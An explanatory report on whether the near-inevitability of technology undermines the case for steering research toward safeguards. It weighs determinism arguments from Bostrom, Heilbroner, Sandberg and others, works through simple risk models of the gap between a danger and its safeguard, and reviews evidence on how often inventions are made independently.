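# If technology is largely inevitable, is it still worth steering research toward safer technologies?

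## What do "inevitable technology" and "steering research" mean?

Differential technological development is the proposal that governments, foundations and companies should slow the technologies that could do great harm and speed up the ones that protect people from them, so that the protection is ready by the time the danger arrives. A method for making vaccines quickly is far more useful if it exists before anyone can engineer a pandemic virus than if it comes five years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the idea in 2002, with nanotechnology, biotechnology and very advanced artificial intelligence in mind.

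Many people believe that as long as science continues, most important technologies will be developed eventually, whoever funds them. If so, it is not obvious what a funder gains by choosing carefully. Whether this belief defeats the proposal to steer research depends on what "inevitable" means, and people use the word in quite different ways.

### The futility objection

Bostrom set out the objection, which he rejects, in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines that outthink humans. *Differential technological development*, an online summary of the subject, reprints the passage. A policymaker proposes to cut funding for a research field because she worries about a hypothetical technology that might grow out of it. The researchers reply that the cut would prevent nothing, because if the technology is feasible, others will develop it regardless of her scruples. The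 more power it promises, they say, the surer everyone can be that "somebody, somewhere, will be motivated to pursue it". Bostrom disagrees because he thinks that when a technology arrives, who makes it and the circumstances of its arrival matter as well as whether it exists.

Some arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose that 200 groups could each develop a certain technology over the next few decades, and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98.2 per cent. Removing one group leaves the chance at about 98.2 per cent. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg makes a similar point without numbers. He argues that the objection requires only that many separate people do the work and that any large group contains a few outliers, not that technology has a will of its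 own.

Bostrom noticed that scientists raise the objection against funding cuts but almost never against increases. Yet if researchers abroad will do the work anyway, a bigger grant at home makes no difference either. He suspects self-interest, but he also offers a more respectable explanation. Suppose a technology gives a small benefit B to its inventors and the country that sponsors them, and does a larger harm H to everybody. A researcher who is sure that rivals will build it compares B − H (build it) with −H (abstain). Building it is better by B, however large H is, even for someone who cares about everybody's welfare.

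This argument depends on being sure that rivals will build the technology anyway. Let q be the chance that abstaining prevents the harm. Abstaining is then worth −(1 − q)H, and it beats building whenever qH is larger than B. In the example with 200 groups, the chance that none of the other 199 succeeds is about 1.8 per cent. That is the value of q for a group certain of its own success, so the group should drop out if the harm is more than about 56 times the benefit. The quantity at issue is called replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work if one actor did not. The futility objection requires replaceability to be complete, or so close to complete that the remainder does not matter, but even a very small remainder matters if the technology is terrible enough.

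### Determinism about society and determinism about technology

Scholars call the belief behind the objection technological determinism, and usually reject it. The term covers two claims. Determinism about society is the claim that technologies shape how people live together. Determinism about technology is the claim that technologies develop along their own course, driven by science or earlier technologies, regardless of what people want.

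In *Introductory essay*, the opening chapter of a reader on the social shaping of technology, the sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) find a partial truth in technological determinism, the view that technology determines how society develops. Their example is the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup. White held that stirrups let a rider strike hard without falling off, that this way of fighting required expensive horses, armour and training, and that Frankish society reorganised itself around a landed warrior class to pay for it. But the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England. MacKenzie and Wajcman conclude that technology is one cause among many, alongside trade, land and politics, and that a simple version of determinism is false, though a softer version may well be true.

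They are much more critical of determinism about technology. They argue that engineers start with problems and goals and turn to science for help, rather than working out what to build from the latest scientific advance. The problems and goals therefore explain at least as much of what gets built as the science does. They also object that the determinist view "promotes a passive attitude to technological change", because it leads people to think about adapting to technology when they could be shaping it. That may be a real effect of believing in determinism, but the belief could have that effect and still be true.

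The only kind of determinism that undermines the case for steering research is determinism about technology, the view that inventions arrive when they do regardless of what funders choose. The separate claim that technology determines how society develops gives funders more reason to take care. If the stirrup really did produce feudalism, for example, then it matters a good deal which inventions come first.

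The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) had already separated the two questions in *Do Machines Make History?*. He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner asked whether the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill, and how each machine affects the people who work with it. He was cautious about the second question. He argued that a technology requires a certain kind of workforce and supervision, but claimed little beyond that. He expected computers to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but could not tell whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge of them.

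He thought that the technical conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so hydroelectric plants could not come before the steam-mill, nor nuclear power before electricity. He admitted that he knew of no empirical studies to base this on, and asked only that readers find it plausible enough to investigate.

Even so, Heilbroner gave society a large role in shaping technology. He observed that the system of interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but took root in neither because it lacked government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He concluded that determinism was a problem of a particular period, when technical change had been unleashed but the means of guiding it were still rudimentary. On that view, technology looks autonomous partly because nobody has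 built the institutions to direct it, which gives little support to the claim that directing it is futile.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber later distinguished three senses of "determinism" in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a 1994 collection edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx. A blog review of the collection lists them as normative, nomological and unintended-consequence accounts. Roughly, a normative account says that a society has let technical standards such as efficiency settle questions it used to argue about. A nomological account says that technological causes lead to social effects in a law-like way, and the review puts Heilbroner's essay in this group. An unintended-consequence account says that technologies have effects nobody chose. Bimber thought that only the nomological account deserves to be called determinism, that a theory of history strict enough to qualify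 would be implausible, and that historians would do better to drop the word. He was arguing mainly against determinism about society, so someone could agree with all of this and still think that gene editing was bound to come.

### What a determinist may take to be fixed

Determinism about technology can be weaker or stronger. It might cover only which capabilities people eventually attain, or also the order in which they attain them, the dates, the designs, or the developers.

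The claim that powered flight was inevitable can be weak or strong. It is easy to believe that people were going to fly eventually, and fairly easy to believe that flight had to wait for a light engine. Sandberg recounts that Emanuel Swedenborg pointed out in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight. It is a stronger claim that flight had to come within a few years of 1900, and a stronger one still that the machine had to have fixed wings and a propeller. The sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, whom Heilbroner quotes, counted 21 basically different means of flying. Gilfillan offered the count as evidence that inventions arrive in clusters and so must have common causes, but it is also evidence that wanting a capability does not settle the design. Nobody thinks that the Wright brothers in particular had to be the inventors.

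In this report, mild technological determinism is the view that most important technological capabilities will eventually be attained if research continues, though their dates, order and developers may vary. Strong technological determinism is the view that the order and approximate dates are also fixed. A person can be very confident in the mild view and have no opinion about the strong one.

The mild view does not by itself imply a fixed order. The best reason to believe in one is that technologies have prerequisites. Heilbroner notes that a steam engine needs some knowledge of how steam behaves, and also an industry that can cast large iron cylinders accurately, which gave Watt and Boulton a great deal of trouble. Sandberg adds that telescopes need clear glass and the telegraph needs electricity. But prerequisites only place a technology after the things it depends on. Glass comes before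 the telescope and electricity before the telegraph, but this doesn't determine whether the telescope or the telegraph comes first. Mathematicians call this a partial order. For a funder who wants a safeguard to arrive before a danger, the question is whether the safeguard depends on the danger. If neither depends on the other, prerequisites leave the order open.

The claim that technologies will arrive on fixed dates requires an even stronger assumption, such as a law of growth. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on an advanced microchip doubles in a set period. MacKenzie and Wajcman cite it as the standard case of a trend that people treat almost as a law of nature, and note that the period was originally a year and had since become 18 months.

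The table below places the two grades beside Heilbroner's position and Bostrom's completion conjecture, which the next pages explain.

| | Mild determinism | Strong determinism | Heilbroner | Completion conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual capabilities | Most important ones, if research continues | Most important ones, if research continues | Broad stages of production technology, in societies that pursue it | All important basic ones, if research continues |
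| Order | Open | Fixed | Fixed in outline | Open |
| Dates | Open | Roughly fixed | Open | Open |
| Designs | Open | Open | Partly social | Open |
| Developers | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Some of the dispute between determinists and their critics comes from looking at different grades of inevitability over different periods. In the 1994 collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, Thomas Misa argued that large-scale claims about technology do not hold up in close study of particular cases, but that such study misses large trends. A historian who follows one firm for ten years finds choices everywhere, while someone who compares the year 1500 with the year 2000 finds that technology has accumulated. Sandberg similarly says that most research on path dependence (the influence of early and sometimes accidental choices on which technology prevails later) covers fairly short periods, so it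 does not directly contradict a claim about the whole of history.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009) gives an unusually careful statement of mild determinism in *The Future of Humanity*. His modest version is that if technological development continues on a broad front, one might expect people to obtain most of the important basic capabilities in the long run. His bolder version, the technological completion conjecture, is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology counts as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

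The change from "most" to "all" makes the conjecture stronger than mild determinism. It is quite weak in another respect, because it concerns capabilities, and several different machines may provide the same capability. If people had learned to fly with airships instead of airplanes, that would still fit the conjecture.

Bostrom describes two ways a capability could arrive even if nobody gives it priority. People may reach it indirectly, through some other technology, or instruments and general understanding may improve until the neglected direct path takes very little effort. On this account, a funder who ignores a field today only delays the work until it is easier.

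Bostrom stresses that the conjecture is not a tautology and gives two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people try. Or some important capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though other research continues. A permanent, watertight worldwide ban would produce the second case. Sandberg treats the prospect of world-ending technologies as a good reason to try, through coordinated action, to stop the conjecture from coming true.

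The conjecture is conditional on research continuing. Bostrom notes that one might accept it and still believe that research will effectively cease before technological development is complete. Human extinction would certainly end research. If a weapon killed everybody when a defence was still ten years from completion, the defence would never arrive, and the conjecture would still be true. So the conjecture assures us that dangers and safeguards will both be developed only if people survive long enough to go on doing research.

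The conjecture also doesn't say when any capability will arrive. Bostrom says explicitly that people might attain some capabilities sooner by directing research funding one way rather than another, but he thinks the final set of capabilities doesn't depend on such short-term choices. The delays can be long. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and most of it did not exist until 1991, although Sandberg mentions that the machining of Babbage's day would probably have been good enough. The lack of a deadline makes the conjecture hard to test, since a defender can always answer that a missing capability has not arrived yet, and limits its use to someone deciding on a grant for the next five years.

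Sandberg explains why the idea that people will do everything doable is false if taken literally. Intelligent life has access to finite resources, because the expansion of the universe limits how much anyone can reach, and probably to finite time, because protons are likely to decay. Meanwhile, the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts. Ten kinds of part, arranged in a line of 100, give 10¹⁰⁰ arrangements, while the observable universe holds roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. There must therefore be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build.

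Sandberg himself calls this complaint uninteresting, since almost all of those machines would be useless or would do the same thing as another machine. He cares about whether an advanced civilisation has every significant capability or could get a missing one if somebody needed or wanted it. This revision is sensible, but it changes the claim. A civilisation that could build a certain weapon but never wants to would satisfy Sandberg's version and refute Bostrom's. Sandberg does not expect this to happen often, because one person's desire to build something may be enough. His example is He Jiankui, who edited the genes of human embryos without state oversight.

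### Differential technological development

Steering research means changing how fast technologies develop relative to one another. This is less ambitious than permanently preventing a technology. It also differs from speeding up science in general, which would bring both dangers and safeguards sooner.

The practice may be very old. Sandberg traces it to the school of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period, whose members tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also spread knowledge of defensive warfare to cities under attack, hoping to make conquest impractical.

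Steering research toward safer technologies is recent as a general principle. Sandberg credits Bostrom's 2014 book, but passages in *Differential technological development* show that Bostrom had the idea in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. There he wanted defences against nanotechnological weapons in place before many independent powers could attack with them. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological warfare agents for as long as possible. He considered a development neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it first and gains an advantage over its potential enemies.

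Bostrom's general formula in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is to slow dangerous and harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or other technologies. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues proposed a different wording in 2022, which Sandberg adopts: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." Under Bostrom's formula, a funder has to decide which technologies are dangerous and which are beneficial. Under the newer one, the funder considers how a given technology changes the risk from another. That suits many real cases better, because a technology such as DNA sequencing is hard to label as good or bad on its own, but a funder may still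 be able to say that it would help to have cheap sequencing in hospitals before a particular kind of pathogen becomes easy to make.

Both wordings allow for slowing technologies down as well as speeding them up. Sandberg concentrates on speeding up because he thinks attempts to hold a technology back have a mixed record. He describes three kinds of technology worth having early, all called "safeguards" in this report.

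A safety technology modifies a dangerous technology so that it does less harm. Sandberg's example is carbon capture, which reduces the emissions of a power plant that still burns fossil fuel. A defensive technology protects people from the danger without changing its source, as a vaccine does against a virus that somebody has released. A substitute technology does the same job as the dangerous one with less risk, which gives people less reason to use the dangerous one. Solar panels, for example, can replace a coal-fired plant. Substitutes can bring their own risks. Petroleum products helped whales by making whale oil unnecessary, but emissions from petroleum are now one reason people want carbon capture.

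## If a technology will come anyway, what is left to change?

Bostrom's answer to the futility objection doesn't deny that technologies are inevitable. He grants the point for the sake of argument and asks what else about a technology a funder could change. His reply, as *Differential technological development* quotes it, comes to this:

1. Somebody will eventually develop the technology, whatever any one funder does.
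2. How much good or harm it does depends partly on when it arrives, who develops it and in what context.
3. Funding and other policies can affect when it arrives, who develops it and in what context.
4. So a funder can affect how much good or harm the technology does, even though it is certain to arrive.

It follows only that a funder can make a difference. The difference may be small, the funder may not know which way to steer research, and the effort may not be worthwhile. The first premise is a concession, since a funder who could prevent the technology altogether would have even more influence.

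Anyone who raises the futility objection against a budget cut will find it awkward to deny the third premise. Bostrom remarks that scientists almost never raise the objection against increases. Researchers who ask for a bigger grant normally promise that results will come sooner, or that their own country will have them before a competitor does. Both promises make sense only if money affects when a technology arrives and who develops it. At most, this shows that some people hold inconsistent views. They might be wrong about what grants do, and settling that takes evidence about funding.

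An example makes the second premise easier to believe. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines or antibiotics had to come after long sea voyages. Had they come first, he argues, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. There is some historical support for this idea, since Chinese records describe inoculation against smallpox in 1549 and the practice may be several centuries older. It is still optimistic, because somebody would have had to carry the technique to the Americas and want to use it there. But although ocean-going ships and vaccines both arrived eventually, having vaccines first could have saved many of the people who died in between.

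Bostrom makes the same point about his completion conjecture. Even if it is true, the results may depend on the order in which people obtain capabilities, the laws and customs that govern their use, the choices of individuals and institutions, and luck. People may also obtain a capability and never use it.

### A danger with a known date

The period of vulnerability is the time between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the arrival of an adequate safeguard. How much timing matters is easiest to see if we pretend that both dates are known.

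Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10, and a safeguard that ends the risk arrives in year 14. In between, the risk of a catastrophe is 5 per cent a year, at a continuous rate, so the chance of getting through t years unharmed is e^(−0.05t). Over the four years, the risk is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 per cent.

If a funder brings the safeguard forward two years, to year 12, the risk falls to 1 − e^(−0.1), about 9.5 per cent. Delaying the danger by two years has the same effect. But if the funder brings both forward two years, the danger arrives in year 8 and the safeguard in year 12, so people are still unprotected for four years and the risk remains about 18 per cent.

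A mild determinist can accept all these figures, because in each case both technologies arrive if people survive long enough to develop them. The funder who speeds up the safeguard removes nearly half of the risk without preventing any invention.

The benefit of getting a safeguard two years sooner depends on how dangerous the unprotected period is. At a rate of 50 per cent a year instead of 5, four unprotected years carry a risk of 86 per cent and two carry 63 per cent. At the higher rate, a funder has to close almost the whole gap to make the world reasonably safe. Once a safeguard is due to arrive before the danger, speeding it up further adds no protection. If the danger is due in year 10, a safeguard in year 7 is no better than one in year 9.

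The example assumes that the safeguard works completely and that people use it as soon as it exists. Sandberg mentions permissive action links, devices that began to reduce the risk of misuse of nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The military resented them, adopted them many years late, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. The period of vulnerability therefore ends when people use a safeguard properly, which may be long after its invention. If a safeguard only cuts the annual risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and nothing better ever follows, the chance of catastrophe over the next century is still 63 per cent, so getting the safeguard two years sooner would mostly postpone the disaster.

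### When nobody knows the dates

Real funders don't know when the danger and the safeguard will arrive, so treating the dates as random is more realistic. Suppose the danger arrives at a rate d of 0.10 per year and the safeguard at a rate s of 0.05, so the average wait is ten years for the danger and twenty for the safeguard. While the danger exists without the safeguard, a catastrophe occurs at a rate λ of 0.05 per year, as before.

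Two things have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. The danger must arrive before the safeguard. At every moment the chances that each will be the next to arrive are in the ratio d to s, so the danger comes first with probability d/(d + s). A catastrophe must then happen before the safeguard arrives, which by the same reasoning has probability λ/(λ + s). The overall risk is

d/(d + s) × λ/(λ + s).

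With these numbers it is 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3. The table gives the result of changing one or more of the rates.

| Change | Chance that the danger comes first | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Safeguard twice as fast | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Danger half as fast | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Both technologies twice as fast | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Catastrophe half as likely each year | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
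| All three rates doubled | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

This model also assumes inevitability, since any technology with a constant positive rate of arrival eventually arrives if people survive long enough. Yet the risk varies by a factor of two across the table.

Speeding up the safeguard makes it more likely to come first and shortens the wait if it doesn't. Slowing the danger only affects which comes first. To get the risk down to 1/6 by slowing the danger alone, a funder would have to cut the danger's rate to a quarter. This gives Sandberg's preference for speeding up safeguards some support beyond the mixed record of bans, although slowing one field may be much cheaper than doubling the speed of another.

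In the model, who develops the technology, and in what context, mostly affects λ, the annual chance of catastrophe. Suppose a cautious government builds the dangerous technology and keeps others from getting it, and this halves λ. The overall risk then falls from 1/3 to 2/9, even though neither technology's arrival date changes.

The model crudely assumes that research never gets closer to success, so after ten years of work on the safeguard, the expected wait is still twenty years. Real projects usually accumulate results, and a safeguard that narrowly loses the race would probably arrive soon afterwards. The comparisons between rows are therefore more trustworthy than the fractions themselves.

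### What happens if everything speeds up

General acceleration made no difference in the example with known dates, but in the random model it reduced the risk from 1/3 to 2/9. The results differ because "acceleration" means something different in each example, not because the second model is random.

In the example with known dates, the funder brought both technologies forward by the same number of years, so the gap between them stayed the same. In the random model, the funder doubled the speed of research, which halved every wait, including the wait for the safeguard after the danger had arrived. Doubling the speed of research from today would also halve the gap in the example with known dates. The danger would arrive in year 5 and the safeguard in year 7, leaving two unprotected years and a risk of about 9.5 per cent.

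This benefit depends on the catastrophe rate per calendar year staying the same while research speeds up. That assumption may be reasonable for a weapon that would be used only in a war, if faster science doesn't make wars more frequent. It is less reasonable if faster progress also makes the weapon cheaper and more widely available. If λ doubles along with the other two rates, the risk returns to 1/3. So general acceleration reduces risk only if it speeds up protection more than it increases the catastrophe rate.

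Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) raises a similar problem about humanity's whole future. It considers a burst of progress that puts science, the economy, institutions and morals all one year ahead of where they would have been. Whether this is good depends on what eventually ends human history.

Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose that life is worth 1 unit this year, 2 next year, and so on, and that humanity ends after ten years. The total is 55. If progress jumps ahead by a year and humanity still ends on the same date, as it would if an asteroid were the cause, people get the years worth 2 to 11, for a total of 65. But if the cause is an invention that also comes a year sooner, people get only the years worth 2 to 10, for a total of 54, which is the original total minus this year's 1 unit.

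The essay doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely. It notes that there is little natural extinction risk for progress to reduce, while progress seems to be introducing larger human-made risks. It treats advancing some kinds of progress relative to others as a separate proposal, which could greatly change how long humanity lasts. It also points out that if advancing everything is bad on balance and advancing some parts is good, then advancing the remaining parts must be even worse than advancing everything, which is an uncomfortable implication for people who like progress in general.

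### When the safeguard has to come second

Bostrom's reply is weaker if a safeguard depends on the danger it is meant to prevent, but many safeguards don't. Allan Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the seatbelt as an example in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A seatbelt doesn't require a combustion engine, and people could have imagined faster vehicles and seen the value of restraining a passenger in a collision. Drivers could have had seatbelts as soon as they had cars, instead of waiting decades.

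Other safeguards have to wait until the technology exists. Sandberg notes that when a technology spreads slowly or unevenly, people can watch what it does and develop protection against it, as they did with cars. Similarly, a vaccine against a particular virus may require a sample of it.

Suppose that work on the safeguard can only begin once the danger exists. The danger is then certain to come first, so the risk in the random model is λ/(λ + s), or 1/2 with the numbers above. Slowing the danger would delay the dangerous interval without changing this risk. But either doubling the speed of work on the safeguard or halving the annual chance of catastrophe would still cut the risk to 1/3.

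A funder may also be able to start part of the work early. If a safeguard needs four years of research after the danger appears, but researchers could do two of those years' work beforehand by developing general methods, preparation cuts the risk in the known-dates example from 18 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Sandberg suggests vaccines against a whole class of pathogens, which researchers could develop before knowing which one somebody will modify. In an even clearer case, engineers are developing encryption that will withstand quantum computers before anyone has one powerful enough to break today's encryption. They can do this because they already know a good deal about what such a machine could do.

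A worse problem arises if research on the safeguard also brings the danger closer. Suppose a programme brings the safeguard forward by two years but the danger forward by three. The unprotected interval grows from four years to five, and the risk rises from 18 per cent to 22 per cent. The funder meant to reduce the risk but raised it, which is why it matters so much whether anyone can tell safe research from dangerous research in advance.

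So prerequisites defeat the reply only if they fix both the order in which the technologies arrive and the time between them. This could happen if the only way to develop a safeguard were to observe the dangerous technology in use for four years. No amount of money would shorten the wait, so a funder could only try to make those years less dangerous, for instance by limiting who has the technology.

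### When nothing lasting happens in between

A determinist can also accept that funding changes when a technology arrives but deny that the timing matters. If the world ends up in the same condition whether the technology comes in 2040 or 2050, a funder who brings it forward changes only the ten years in between.

In an essay excerpted in *Differential technological development*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar argument about progress in general. He argues that progress today doesn't make our distant descendants any better off. Economic, technological and social progress have limits, which he says people will reach long before human society ends, so those descendants will live in a world where further improvements are very modest in any case. Christiano was replying to people who reason that adding to progress must be extremely valuable because progress has made life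 much better. He accepts that it has, but rejects their conclusion.

He illustrates this by replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The nineteenth century would be a lot more pleasant for the people living in it, but "in the long run all of the same things happen", only a hundred years sooner. He concludes that general progress modestly improves long-term welfare, but has a much smaller effect than changing which kinds of progress come first.

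How much more reducing risk is worth than speeding up progress depends on how long the future is. Suppose humanity could survive for a million years at the level where progress stops. Bringing everything forward by a century would gain at most another hundred years at that level, and only if the end date stayed the same. Reducing the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would be worth 10,000 years of it. If the future were only 10,000 years long, the two would be worth the same. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations may reasonably prefer faster progress.

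Christiano's argument favours steering over general acceleration, but a critic can use it against much steering too. A safeguard that arrives two years early would also have arrived anyway, so it makes a lasting difference only if something happens in those two years that people can't undo later.

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* plots the value of humanity over time as a curve and measures the effect of an action by the area between the old curve and the new one. The area is small if a technology comes early and the two curves soon meet again, but if a catastrophe permanently drops one curve to zero, the area includes all the value that would have come afterwards.

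MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turn the same concern into a formula. They take some feature of the world, such as a headache or the survival of civilisation, and ask how much of its value is due to a particular event. Let V be the total value the feature contributes if the event happens and T the time it lasts, and let ΔV and ΔT be the changes that the event makes. Then:

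- Significance is ΔV/ΔT, the average value per unit of the extra time.
- Persistence is T, the time the feature lasts.
- Contingency is ΔT/T, the share of that time that depends on the event.

Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency gives ΔV. Contingency is 0 if the event makes no difference to how long the feature lasts, and 1 if the feature would not have existed without the event. In their example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four periods. Without the event it is present only in the second and third periods, and with the event it is present in all four. Its persistence is 4, its contingency is 1/2 and its significance is 4.5, so the event adds 9, the sum of the contributions from the first and last periods.

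Mild determinism implies that most inventions have very low contingency. In the earlier example, a funder brings a safeguard forward from year 14 to year 12. If human civilisation lasts until year 1,000 whatever happens, people have the safeguard for 988 years instead of 986, so the contingency is 2/988, or about 0.2 per cent. The safeguard's persistence is enormous, but almost none of it is due to the funder.

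If the catastrophe in the interval would be human extinction, we can consider the survival of civilisation instead. MacAskill and colleagues allow expected durations in place of actual ones when outcomes are uncertain. Bringing the safeguard forward raises the chance of getting through the interval from about 82 to about 90 per cent, which raises the expected duration of civilisation from roughly 821 years to 906. The contingency is 85/906, or about 9 per cent. The funder does the same thing in both cases, but the contingency is more than forty times as high when the possible disaster is one from which people can't recover.

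The formula is less helpful about who develops a technology. Suppose a careful government builds a technology in place of a reckless one, and it lasts just as long either way. Then ΔT is zero, contingency is zero and calculating significance requires dividing by zero, although the choice of developer may have mattered a lot. The same paper sketches an alternative in which contingency is ΔV/V, the share of the feature's value that depends on the event. That version suits Bostrom's reply better, because he cares about the circumstances in which a technology arrives as well as its date.

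Events short of extinction can also have lasting effects. According to Sandberg, the first technology to arrive can affect later ones by attracting most of the investment, setting a standard, gaining a network of users that rivals can't match, or shaping public attitudes and regulation. Dafoe thinks that many claims of this sort are overstated, and that the technologies that won would often have won anyway because they were better or cheaper. If he is right, early advantages fade and timing usually matters less than Sandberg suggests.

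A temporary difference may still be worth funding. A vaccine that comes two years early saves people who would otherwise have died in those two years, whether or not it changes the distant future. Christiano's argument gives funders who care about the very long run a reason to look for irreversible harms, but it doesn't give a health charity a reason to be indifferent to when a vaccine arrives.

### How much determinism would defeat steering?

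Steering research can still reduce risk even if mild determinism is true. Mild determinism holds in every case above where people survive, and the risk still depends heavily on how much time passes between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the arrival of its safeguard.

Strong determinism does threaten the case for steering, but how much depends on how approximate the "approximate dates" are. Suppose that nothing a funder does can move either technology by more than six months. In the known-dates example, steering could then at most delay the danger to year 10.5 and bring the safeguard forward to year 13.5. That would cut the risk from 18 per cent to about 14 per cent, which is a large benefit if the catastrophe would kill everybody. If funders can't move the dates at all, differential technological development is futile, because it depends on changing their relative timing.

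Even that would not refute all of Bostrom's reply. Who builds a technology, and how carefully they look after it, can still change the annual chance of catastrophe. To refute the whole reply, a determinist would have to claim that the developers and the circumstances are inevitable too, which is very hard to believe. But someone who objects only to steering research would just need to show that the interval between a danger and its safeguard stays about the same however people spend their money.

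## Does history show that technologies arrive whoever works on them?

Steering research toward safer technologies would not work if the intervals between inventions stayed about the same whoever did the work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) come unusually close to claiming this in *The future of AI is already written*. They expect people to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anybody chooses now.

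The three of them founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate every job in the economy, and they end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply. People are easier to recruit to such a project if they believe it will happen without them. That is a good reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The case for a fixed course

Like Heilbroner, Barnett and colleagues start with the prerequisites for inventions. Prerequisites alone don't determine the order of many inventions, so Barnett and colleagues add evidence that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same electrolytic process for extracting aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. In 1876, Alexander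 Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design.

Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years. Yet both civilisations had irrigation, street grids around public plazas, currency, tax officials and standing armies. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem that societies face.

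Their recent example is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model became available only around 2020, so GPT-4 followed within about two years.

Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology, comparing humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can slow but never keep from the valley floor. This concession matters more than they acknowledge, because if people can delay one technology by five years without delaying another, they can reverse the order of any two that were due less than five years apart. The stream comparison alone therefore doesn't show that the order is fixed. Barnett and colleagues could answer that nobody can hold back a really advantageous technology for that long, but whether that is true depends on the record of bans.

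### How often do inventors duplicate each other?

A multiple is a discovery or invention that two or more people make independently at about the same time. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 in 1922. They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to *What Technology Wants* (Kelly, 2010), which defends a form of inevitability. Six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to railways, and Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway may have been inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

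The sociologist Robert Merton had 261 examples of multiples by 1961. He also noticed that scholars had been independently discovering the existence of multiples since the early nineteenth century. Merton thought that multiples were the normal case and that discoveries with only one discoverer, which he called singletons, needed a special explanation. He thought most singletons were multiples cut short when someone published first. He argued that scientists wouldn't worry so much about priority if they didn't expect rivals to reach the same result, which the historian John Hedley Brooke considers one of his more plausible arguments. Kelly adds that abandoned work leaves little trace. He quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who would drop a line of questions when he saw that other authors had taken it up.

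A list of examples can't show how often people invent the same thing independently, because nobody has counted the inventions left off it. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews studies that try to start from a complete set of ideas. In 1966, Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics and the sciences. Some 63 per cent said another researcher had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 per cent said this had already happened on their current project. Clancy reasons that if people are halfway through a project on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5 per cent.

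Structural biologists deposit protein models in an archive before publication, and Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used it to see when two teams had unknowingly been working on closely related proteins. Another group looked for technical terms that more than one paper introduced into evolutionary medicine in the same year. Ina Ganguli and colleagues counted patent interferences, the proceedings in which the US patent office used to decide which of two applicants had invented something first.

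Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, went through about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 that Wikipedia lists as historically important, and looked for other people who had described a workable version, made a serious attempt or come close to succeeding. He left out people who had merely copied, such as Thomas Hancock, who worked out how to vulcanise rubber after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's. He admits that it was often hard to establish whether people had worked independently.

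| Population | Share with independent duplication |
|---|---|
| US patents, about 1996–2012 | 0.02% at most |
| Scientists' research projects, 1966 | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably an overestimate |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970: several successes or near-successes | 38% (72 of 190) |
| The same inventions: several descriptions, attempts or successes | 55% (105 of 190) |

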